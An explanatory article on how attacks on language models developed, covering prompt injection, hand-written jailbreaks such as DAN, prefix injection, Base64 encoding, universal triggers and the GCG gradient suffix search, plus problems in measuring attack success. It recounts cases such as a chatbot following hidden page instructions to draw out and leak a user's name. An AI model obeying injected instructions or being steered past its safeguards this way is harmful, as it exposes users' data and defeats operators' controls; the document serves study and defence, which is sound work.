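# How attacks on large language models evolved, from prompt manipulation to attacks on internal mechanisms

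## What an attack on a language model reads, changes and aims at

A large language model is a program that continues text one piece at a time. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. An attack on a language model is an attempt to defeat that further training, either to get an answer the developer wanted the model to withhold or to make the model obey someone with no authority to instruct it. The first attacks were sentences that anyone could type into a chat window. Later, some attackers ran search programs that produced odd-looking strings of characters, and others edited the numbers inside the model.

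These methods differ in what the attacker must know and which part of the system the attacker acts on. Both differences are easiest to see by following a single request through a model.

### From a request to the next token

Suppose a user types "Write a rude limerick about my landlord." The chat software wraps the sentence in a chat template, fixed markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. A tokeniser then splits the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in that vocabulary, and it starts by looking up the embedding of each token in the input.

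Chat models of this kind are transformers, which means that they process the tokens through a stack of similar layers. The embedding is the starting value of a token's residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads and adds to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the update at layer *l* and token position *i* as

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

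where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at the start of the layer. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step and the way the model encodes word order.) The attention term, Attn, depends on positions 1 to *i*, so it can carry information forward from earlier tokens. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each with its own pattern of where to draw from. The MLP term, short for multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately and transforms what attention has gathered there.

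In the landlord request, the last token of the input is a template marker that opens the assistant's turn. Its embedding is the same whatever the user typed, so information about limericks, landlords or rudeness can reach that position only through attention. Arditi and colleagues concentrate on the template tokens after the instruction because the model forms its response there.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

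$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

Whoever runs the model can set the temperature *T*. A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one. If it always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same input should give the same reply. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, replies vary between attempts.

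A language model's weights are the numbers set during training, which make up its embeddings and its attention, MLP and output components. The models that Arditi and colleagues studied have between 1.8 and 72 billion weights, which stay the same from one request to the next. Activations are the vectors, such as $x_i^{(l)}$, that the model computes while processing a particular input. A user can change the activations by rewording a request, without changing the weights. Editing the weights changes the activations for every later input.

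### Where refusals come from

A model trained only to continue text has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency by fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller, carefully chosen set of examples. Some train directly on conversations containing the replies they want. Others use preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a better reply relative to a worse one. Both methods adjust the weights until, after a harmful request, the tokens that open a refusal ("I'm sorry", "I cannot") are much more probable than the tokens that open an answer.

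The layer equation contains no separate component for rules or permissions. The same additions produce refusals and any other text, and a refusal is likewise a matter of probability. To test how much that matters, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta, 100 times without any attack. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in a common program for running models locally. An automated judge with a fairly strict rubric counted half of the requests as answered at least once. This figure is rough, because some of the replies were incoherent or off the subject and nobody checked the judge against human labels, but it fits the paper's description of safety training as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion".

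### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak makes a model comply with a request that its safety training taught it to refuse. Suppose the landlord's limerick falls under a rule against insulting private individuals, and the model declines. The user then asks for a scene from a play in which a disgruntled tenant recites one, and the model writes it. That is a jailbreak, if a very mild one. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, put the definition formally. The attacker applies a transformation $\mathcal{T}$ to a harmful prompt, the model replies to the transformed prompt, and the jailbreak succeeds if

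$$\mathrm{Judge}\big(M(\mathcal{T}(P_{\mathrm{harm}})),\, P_{\mathrm{harm}}\big) = \text{true}$$

The judge compares the reply with the original request, since the transformed one may look nothing like it.

A prompt injection makes a model follow instructions planted in text that it was only meant to process. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise an email that contains a line telling any AI system to finish with a joke about penguins, and the summary ends with a penguin joke. Safety training does little to prevent this because the planted request is harmless. The model has misjudged whose words count as an instruction. The survey *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure to models that carry out instructions regardless of their source or their author's privileges. The structure of the transformer helps explain it, because the user's request and the email enter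 as one sequence of tokens, and every layer applies the same equation to both.

People often treat prompt injection and jailbreaking as the same thing. Willison, the programmer who coined "prompt injection", objected to this in a 2024 blog post. Under his definition, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted input. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Usage still varies. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that the 2025 list of language-model risks from OWASP, a software security organisation, puts jailbreaking under prompt injection. There is some logic to this, because both attacks use crafted input, and a single piece of planted text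 can do both by asking for something the model would normally refuse. But they need different defences, because training a model to refuse more reliably can stop a jailbreak but not an injected instruction that the model has no reason to refuse.

### Three questions that classify an attack

Anyone with a chat window can read a model's replies. Some interfaces also return token probabilities, which show how close the model came to answering when it refused. An attacker who has the weights can also record activations or compute gradients. A gradient gives the direction and rate at which a chosen score would change if each number in the computation changed slightly. Hong and colleagues classify attackers by this access as black-box (inputs and outputs only), gray-box (limited signals such as log probabilities) or white-box (weights, architecture and gradients). Xu and colleagues instead group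 log probabilities, gradients and activations together as diagnostic signals. Their grouping makes sense for designing a search algorithm, because each of these signals can be used to check whether a failed attempt was still an improvement, but it is less useful for judging who could carry out the attack.

Any attacker can change the model's input text. An attacker who runs the model on their own hardware can also add to or subtract from the activations while the model generates a reply, or edit the weights and keep the altered copy. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that older research on attacks against image classifiers excluded changes to the model, because an attacker who could retrain a classifier could trivially make it inaccurate, which would teach researchers nothing. With language models, attackers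 want the harmful information the model can produce, so retraining now counts as an attack. Decoding settings such as temperature also affect the output, but they act after the last layer and are not text, activations or weights.

An attacker can define the goal in terms of the model's output or its internal state. For example, the attacker may try to raise the probability that the reply opens with agreement, or to move the activations at some layer towards those that harmless requests produce. In both cases the attacker wants a harmful answer, but measures and optimises a different quantity to get it.

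Attacks range from "behavioural" to "mechanism-level", depending on what they read, change and aim at. A purely behavioural attack changes only the input text and is guided only by the model's replies. A mechanism-level attack alters activations or weights, or optimises its input against internal states. Several well-known methods combine elements of both.

| Attack | Reads | Changes | Aims at |
|---|---|---|---|
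| Hand-written jailbreak | Replies | Text | Output |
| Suffix search (2023), which follows gradients to a string that the attacker appends to the request | Gradients | Text | Output |
| Prompts optimised against internal states (2025 and 2026) | Activations | Text | Internal state |
| Fine-tuning (from late 2023) | Training loss and gradients, or nothing internal if a company runs the training | Weights | Output |
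| Subtracting a "refusal direction" while the model runs | Activations | Activations | Internal state |

The suffix search needs white-box access to the model on which it runs, but it produces text, and its goal is an ordinary reply. *LatentBreak* (2025) describes an attack that also produces text, using feedback from the model's internal vectors to choose the words. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which neither of these attacks does, and it often requires less knowledge of the model. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service lets customers change weights they never see. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports a training attack on OpenAI models that weakens refusal itself, so the effect persists after the attack ends, whereas a prompt has to work afresh each time.

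Hong and colleagues treat prompting through a public interface, searching with gradients and altering the model as separate threats to separate deployments, so the table does not rank the attacks by strength. Editing weights requires far more control than typing a prompt, and it may make the model less useful.

### Attack success rate and its limits

Researchers compare attacks by attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which an attack obtains output that a stated judge counts as harmful compliance. Let $q_1, \dots, q_n$ be the requests and $y_{it}$ the model's reply to attempt *t* at request *i*. The judge *J* is a function that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. With up to *K* attempts per request, and following Nguyen and colleagues apart from a detail about stopping early,

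$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{there is a } t \le K \text{ with } J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\big]$$

The result is the fraction of requests for which at least one of *K* attempts succeeds. The replies also depend on how the operator has configured the system, including the system prompt, which is text the operator places before every conversation.

An invented example shows how much these choices can change the figure. The same model receives five requests three times each under the same attack, first without a system prompt and then with one that urges caution. "Empty" means a reply that contains neither a refusal nor anything useful.

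| Request | Three replies, no system prompt | Three replies, cautious system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful, empty, harmful | refusal, harmful, refusal |
| 2 | empty, refusal, harmful | refusal, refusal, empty |
| 3 | refusal, empty, refusal | refusal, refusal, refusal |
| 4 | refusal, refusal, harmful | refusal, refusal, refusal |
| 5 | empty, empty, refusal | empty, refusal, refusal |

With no system prompt, a lenient judge that checks only for refusal phrases gives an ASR of 60% on the first attempt and 100% over three attempts. A strict judge that requires harmful content gives 20% and 60% on the same replies. With the cautious system prompt, the lenient judge's figures fall to 20% and 60%, and the strict judge's to 0% and 20%. The same attack on the same model can therefore score 0% or 100%, depending on the judge, the system prompt and the number of attempts. To measure reliability,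 *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a request only if every attempt succeeds. Under that rule, the lenient judge's 100% with no system prompt falls to 20%.

Published results vary about as much with the scoring method. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and sent them to three open-weight models. Refusal-phrase matching gave an ASR of 96.0%, while a judge model with a rubric for specific and convincing content gave 2.7%. When they read one model's 50 replies, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Strictness alone does not explain the differences between judges, however. For an attack built on nested fiction, the rubric judge gave an ASR of 37.3%, while a third judge, a trained classifier, found no successes.

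A judge's ratings also depend on what text it is given. Hong and colleagues ran the same classifier twice on one set of saved replies. It marked 83% to 94% of them as harmful, depending on which model had helped write the prompts, when the attacker's rewritten prompt served as the description of the harmful behaviour, but 3% to 18% when the original request did. Xu and colleagues' definition requires the original request, but Hong and colleagues suspect that using it misses harmful replies when the attack has changed the request. They chose a judge that is given only the reply.

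Human labels offer a partial check on automated judges. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with majority human verdicts on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task found 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful, so it overstates ASR somewhat. Three general chat models were mostly right when they flagged a reply but found only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. Gao did not tune their instructions, which may explain part of the shortfall. Human annotators also disagree with each other. In the judge validation for *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, two annotators gave the same label to 76.0% of 288 outputs, and the automated judge agreed with each of them slightly more often than that.

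Judge errors would do less harm to comparisons if they were the same everywhere. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show what happens when they are not. If α is the true success rate for a single attempt, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

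A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can make one look safer even when their true rates are the same. For example, suppose both systems have a true rate of 50%, and the judge's TPR and FPR are 0.90 and 0.30 on the first system and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. The judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

An attack's chance of success rises with the number of attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. For *p* = 1%, that is about 60% after 90 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 sampled replies per request, while a suffix search scored 31% with one. They also sampled 50 replies to each of 160 unmodified requests from Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature and reached 83%. That is close to the 88% that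 an earlier study, using a different judge, had reported for its best jailbreak on the same model, and many attacks in that study scored below 60%. A jailbreak that needs fifty tries ought to beat fifty repetitions of the unmodified request, but researchers seldom seem to check this. The attempts also have to differ from one another, as *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) stresses, so sending one fixed prompt a thousand times to a model with greedy decoding counts as a single attempt.

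Arditi and colleagues tested the same weight edit with and without each model's default system prompt. On Llama 2 7B, the attack success rate was 22.6% with the prompt and 79.9% without it. On Alibaba's Qwen 7B, it was 79.2% with the prompt and 74.8% without it. Llama 2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but further tests suggested that the wording alone does not explain the gap. An attacker who can edit weights can also delete the system prompt, so the rate without it is the relevant one for that attacker.

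The test requests can be at fault. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues resampled were supposed to violate company policies, yet they include one for tips on using adult dating apps, and only one of ten in the political activities category clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Compliance with such requests inflates both the 83% and the earlier study's 88%. A low ASR can also make a model look safer than it is. Hong and colleagues found that Ministral 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain requests but to only 24.8% on average once 16 different attacks had rewritten them. In some matched cases, the model answered the plain request but could not understand the encoded or reversed version, and this failure counted as safety.

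## 2014 to mid-2023: trigger phrases, prompt injection and hand-written jailbreaks

Researchers were using gradients to attack neural networks years before ChatGPT. Their early targets were image classifiers, which assign a label such as "panda" to a picture. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model get it wrong, and some altered pictures looked identical to the originals. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simple reason why such small changes could fool a model in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

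A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input *x* by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker adds a small change η, the score becomes

$$w^\top(x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

If an attacker can change each number by at most ε, the most damaging choice is to move every number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This shifts the score by ε*mn*, where *n* is the count of numbers and *m* is the average size of a weight. With ε = 0.007, each change is invisible, but they all move the score in the same direction. If *m* = 0.1, the total shift is 0.7 for a thousand numbers and 105 for 150,000, which is about as many as a small colour photograph contains.

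Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to it for the same trick to work. In place of the weights they used the gradient of the cost *J*, the measure of error that training reduces:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights and *y* for the correct label. In the best-known example, reproduced in reviews such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), this made a classifier label a panda as a "gibbon". With larger changes that still left handwritten digits legible, one network misread 89.4% of the altered images. Training a network of the same kind on such images cut the error to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%, so the weakness lay in particular directions of change that random noise almost never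 produces.

An attacker can make a pixel 0.7% brighter but can't change a word by such a small amount. The gradient at a token's embedding still gives the direction in which to move it, but a small step in that direction usually ends at a vector that doesn't correspond to any token, and the attacker can only submit tokens.

### Universal triggers

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, got round this by using the gradient to choose between whole tokens. They looked for a trigger, a short sequence that pushes a model towards a chosen output whatever text comes with it. If $\mathbf{t}$ is an ordinary input, $\mathbf{t}_{adv}$ the trigger in front of it, $\tilde{y}$ the output the attacker wants and $\mathcal{L}$ a loss that is low when the model *f* produces that output, the task is

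$$\arg\min_{\mathbf{t}_{adv}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{t}\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(\mathbf{t}_{adv};\mathbf{t}))\big]$$

The average over many inputs is what makes the trigger universal. The search starts from a dummy sequence such as "the the the". For the trigger token at position *i*, with embedding $\mathbf{e}_i$, it ranks every token in the vocabulary by

$$(\mathbf{e}' - \mathbf{e}_i)^\top \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i}\mathcal{L}$$

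which estimates how much the loss would change if the token with embedding $\mathbf{e}'$ took that place. Take an invented case with two-dimensional embeddings, where the current token sits at (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, −1). A candidate at (0, 1) has an estimated change of −1.5 and one at (2, 0) has +0.5, so the first looks better. The estimate extends a straight line from the current token, and other tokens may be too far away for it to hold. The search therefore runs the model on the most promising candidates, keeps those with the lowest actual loss, moves to the next position and repeats. The ranking step came from HotFlip, a 2018 method for attacking text classifiers.

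Adding three unrelated words to the start of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The single word "nobody" was enough to mislead models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. When it was added to the start of the second sentence, accuracy on pairs where that sentence originally followed fell from about 89% to below 0.2% on the two models used to find this trigger, and from 90.9% to 0.5% on a third model. Triggers transferred less consistently in question answering, where those that forced a chosen answer on 32% to 48% of questions did so on 4% to 50% with other models.

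GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019, was closer to today's chatbots. Wallace and colleagues searched for a six-token trigger that made it more likely to produce racist text, using thirty racist statements as the target. Of 100 samples generated after the trigger, 63% were explicitly racist, compared with 2% when they supplied only the trigger's one token that named a racial group. The same trigger produced explicit racism in 58% of samples from a version of GPT-2 three times as large.

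The classifier results can be explained by a shortcut that the models had learned. In the training data for the sentence-pair models, "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with the label "contradiction", and the search found it. Other strongly associated words worked almost as well without any search. The GPT-2 trigger was nonsensical to a reader and had no comparable explanation. Such strings are also conspicuous, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple checks can catch them and looks for natural-sounding replacements.

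GPT-2 had no safety training, so its trigger was not a jailbreak. But both ingredients of the 2023 suffix search, a gradient over tokens and a string that transfers to other models, had been published three years before ChatGPT. Some attackers started with gradients and the next wave of attacks used none, so attacks did not move steadily from prompts to the model's internals.

### Prompt injection

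In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, as an online service and kept the weights private, so outsiders could not use the model's gradients to find attacks. They could attack it without gradients because GPT-3 responded to instructions in plain English. Developers built products by writing a fixed instruction, such as "Translate this into French", and pasting the user's text after it. If that text told the model to forget the translation and write a limerick, the model might do so.

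Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble, an American AI safety company, privately reported this weakness to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection". That same month, a Twitter user asked whether services built on GPT-3 were vulnerable to "a prompt-injection attack". The weakness became widely known later that year, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter of malicious inputs that told GPT-3 to ignore its earlier instructions. Willison independently coined the name "prompt injection" that September and popularized it. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, credits Willison, Goodside and a 2022 paper from Preamble's researchers.

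Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, studied the attack systematically about two weeks before ChatGPT's release. They separated goal hijacking, which makes an application print text the attacker chooses, from prompt leaking, which makes it reveal the developer's instructions. Their software, PromptInject, assembles attacks from interchangeable parts, including a command to ignore the preceding text and a row of separator characters that suggests a new section has begun. Perez and Ribeiro report that more capable models were easier to attack. This may be because the skill that lets a model follow a developer's instructions also lets it follow an attacker's. No one had trained the models to resist these attacks, either. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025), a study of models from that period, notes that OpenAI had used reinforcement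 learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer, to turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT, but that RLHF had not yet been applied to prompt injection.

Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the database a query with a gap in it and sending the user's text separately. The database treats that text only as a value to fill the gap, even if it looks like a command. A language model lacks this protection because it receives the developer's text and the user's text through the same channel, and the markers that separate them affect it only as far as it has been trained to follow them. Filtering out injected instructions is also difficult, because an instruction needs no special character or keyword and can be in any language.

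Even if a model could perfectly separate the two kinds of text, it would still have to decide which instructions to follow. Someone who asks an assistant to "deal with this email" wants it to do some of what the sender asks, so the assistant couldn't do the job if it ignored every instruction in the email. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, and advised them to focus on limiting the damage.

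Up to early 2023, the attacker in these cases was usually the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that once a chatbot reads web pages and emails, a stranger can send it instructions through them, which they called indirect prompt injection. One of their targets was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in the user's browser. They hid instructions in HTML comments, which browsers do not display, and the chatbot followed them.

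One attack used a hidden instruction to make the chatbot find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, but didn't specify how. In a test with a researcher playing the user, the chatbot answered a question about the weather, then asked about the user's plans and job. After learning that the user was a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link containing the name in encoded form. Opening the link would have sent the name to the attacker. In a mock email program, an incoming message contained instructions that made the model forward them to everyone in the address book. In another mock-up, an injection made the model talk like a pirate, and the model saved part of the injection to its long-term notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes, and then it started talking like a pirate again.

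These were demonstrations, several of them on test software that Greshake and colleagues had built, and they do not establish how often such attacks would succeed. Instructions planted in code comments also influenced GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, but the effect was much weaker inside larger programs. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, yet it accepted the same kind of text from a web page. Microsoft seems to have screened what users typed but not the web pages the model read.

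### Jailbreaks by hand

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks users were trading prompts that got round its refusals. In the most famous, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), users told the model to play a character with no rules. Later versions added an invented points system in which the character lost points for each refusal. Users also told the model that a "developer mode" was active, set up a fictional computer inside which anything was allowed, or asked for two answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a character who always did the opposite.

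*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, all shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Users had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. These came from 803 accounts, 632 of which posted only one. But 28 accounts kept revising jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and one Discord user published 36 over 250 days. The paper grouped the prompts by similar wording and found 131 families, most of them small and short-lived. Jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, 50% longer than ordinary prompts. The original DAN family averaged 426 tokens. A more elaborate successor, which combined the fake developer mode with orders to ignore earlier instructions and make up answers where necessary, averaged 934. Some jailbreak writers asked readers not to pass a prompt on, apparently to keep OpenAI from noticing it,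 and one family took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit.

To measure how well these prompts worked, Shen and colleagues combined five from each of the 11 largest families with 390 questions on topics that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. On GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, the average ASR was 68.5%, and the best prompt reached 99.8%. Without a jailbreak, the ASR was already 41.0%. The questions covered political lobbying, legal opinions and financial advice, which the policy restricted but the model often discussed. In some of these categories, the jailbreaks succeeded less often than direct questions. For example, GPT-3.5 refused to write campaign emails inside a role-play prompt because the character it was playing had no interest in email, but it wrote them when asked directly.

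OpenAI responded with an update in November 2023, after which more than 70% of the tested prompts had an attack success rate below 10%. But when Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the prompts' success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. Whatever defense OpenAI had added seems to have depended heavily on the exact wording of prompts already in circulation.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

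By mid-2023 there were hundreds of jailbreaks but little understanding of why they worked. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes, both stemming from how developers train models.

They called the first competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. Wei and colleagues point to the training objective of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 was based. In simplified form, training maximises

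$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

where π is the model. The first term rewards replies that people prefer, the second penalises moving too far from the starting model $\pi_0$, and the third keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text. Safety enters only through the reward, so it has to compete with the other terms even while safety training is going on.

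One attack that exploits this is prefix injection, which instructs the model to begin its reply with a cheerful sentence of agreement. The model follows the instruction because it is harmless on its own. Each new token then depends on the text so far, and in ordinary writing a refusal rarely follows enthusiastic agreement, so the model is less likely to refuse. Refusal suppression also targets the opening words, by forbidding apologies, disclaimers and words such as "cannot". Role-play prompts like DAN combine many instructions about a character with a required opening.

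The second cause, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training covers a much smaller range of text than the model learns to read in its first round of training. For example, Base64 is a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had learned to read it from its training text, but probably no one had trained it to refuse requests written that way. Attacks that use simple ciphers, Morse code or words split into pieces exploit the same gap.

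Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including controls, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from the two companies' own safety tests and labelled the replies by hand. An attack succeeded if the reply was on topic, whether or not it was accurate. Some of the results were:

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
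| Same, with "Hello!" as the prefix | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| Same, with the rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 request and reply | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 request only | 9% | 0% |
| AIM, a popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Best combination of several methods | 94% | 81% |
| At least one attack succeeds | 100% | 100% |

The controls are the most useful part because they test whether any strange instruction could distract the model. If it could, "Hello!" should have worked as well as an enthusiastic yes, and reversed rules as well as the originals, but both did worse. The counts are small, though. On GPT-4, the gap between 22% and 6% is seven requests against two, and on Claude prefix injection alone never worked. The evidence for the combined attacks is stronger, because the best of them also succeeded on 93% of 317 further requests with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude,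 and Wei and colleagues had not looked at those requests when they designed it.

AIM never worked on Claude, apparently because Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role-play. Claude refused AIM prompts even when the request inside was harmless, so it seems to have learned to recognise the role-play format. This training did not stop other methods, and at least one of them worked for each of the 32 requests.

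Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve the problem by themselves. The Base64 attack succeeded only 3% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo because the model could not decode the request, and 91% of its replies were too confused to classify. GPT-4 could decode the request and often answered it. Each new skill may therefore need its own safety training, and a filter that runs on a weaker model will miss whatever it cannot decode. This comparison covers only two models and one encoding, so it shows that a vulnerability can appear with scale, but not how often that happens.

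In theory, translation into languages with little training data should be another case of mismatched generalisation, and Wei and colleagues list translation as a way to disguise a request. The evidence is less clear, because the attack success rate that Nguyen and colleagues measured for such translations depended heavily on the judge. A model that does not refuse a harmful request in Zulu may have failed to detect the harm, or it may just handle Zulu poorly.

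### What the explanation leaves open

The two causes were useful for inventing attacks but are less useful for classifying them. Wei and colleagues classify prompts that forbid long words as competing objectives, because the usual refusals are full of such words, and prompts that demand an unusual output format as mismatched generalisation. Both kinds of prompt change the style of the reply, and either could work for either reason. Base64 attacks also involve both causes. They succeed far more often when the reply is encoded too, and Wei and colleagues attribute this to the partly written reply, which normally helps the model to refuse but does so less when encoded. Prefix injection also exploits the model's dependence on what it has already written. More recent work still treats the explanation as something to test. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) combines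 attacks that a model can resist one at a time, on the hypothesis that together they fall outside what its safety training covered. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a "prominent hypothesis" and the failures themselves insufficiently understood.

A larger gap is what happens inside the model. Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation describe training, but Wei and colleagues could observe only replies. They acknowledged that without access to the models they had only "indirect confirmation" of their ideas. If a model answers a harmful request in Base64, for example, it may have decoded the request without detecting the harm, or it may have detected the harm but failed to refuse. The reply would be the same, but the first model would need to learn to recognise harm in more kinds of text, while the second would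 need to learn to refuse when it detects harm. Telling the two apart requires examining the model's activations, which researchers began to do for jailbreak prompts in 2024.

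## 2023: attack strings found by following gradients

Writing jailbreaks by hand took time and imagination, and in early 2023 no program could do it reliably. Carlini and colleagues tested existing search methods on chat models that year and found that even the best often failed, despite having full access to the weights. In July, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) described a search that worked, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG appends an adversarial suffix to a harmful request and changes the suffix one token at a time, looking for changes that make a compliant reply more likely. It combines the token gradients used earlier to find universal triggers with the agreeable opening used in prefix injection.

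### The target and the loss

The search needs a score that shows whether a suffix is getting closer to working. The probability of one particular harmful answer would be a poor choice, because most requests have many possible answers and every new request would need its own. Zou and colleagues instead used the probability of an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it. For the landlord request, the target would be "Sure, here is a rude limerick about your landlord". If $x_{1:n}$ is the whole input, including the suffix, and $x^\star$ is the target with its *H* tokens, the loss is

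$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p\big(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}\big)$$

The probability of the target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose the tokens of a three-token target have probabilities 0.01, 0.8 and 0.9. The target's probability is then 0.0072, and the loss is 4.9. If a better suffix raises the first token's probability to 0.5, the target's probability rises to 0.36 and the loss falls to 1.0.

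Repeating the request in the target steers the search away from suffixes that change the subject. If the target were only "Sure", a suffix could succeed by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke. The loss covers only the opening of the response, so the attacker doesn't need to know the harmful answer. As with prefix injection, the attacker relies on the model to continue as it began.

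### The search

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Even changing a single token in a suffix gives 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 options. Running the model on all of them at every step would take far too long, so GCG uses a gradient to decide which ones to try.

A token can be written as a one-hot vector, a list of 32,000 numbers with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the table of embeddings picks out the token's embedding. The model's output is therefore a smooth function of the list, and the attacker can compute

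$$\nabla_{e_{x_i}}\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) \in \mathbb{R}^{|V|}$$

where $e_{x_i}$ is the one-hot vector at position *i* and |*V*| is the vocabulary size. This gives one number for every token that could go in that position. The numbers rank the replacements exactly as the score for universal triggers did, because the two differ only by a constant.

GCG keeps the best 256 tokens at each of the 20 positions, which leaves 5,120 possible swaps. It draws 512 of them at random, runs the model on each and makes the swap with the lowest actual loss. Zou and colleagues repeated this for 500 steps, or 256,000 model evaluations per suffix. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, chose one position at each step and tried replacements only there. GCG spreads the same number of evaluations over the whole suffix, so it is less likely to waste a step on a position where no change would help.

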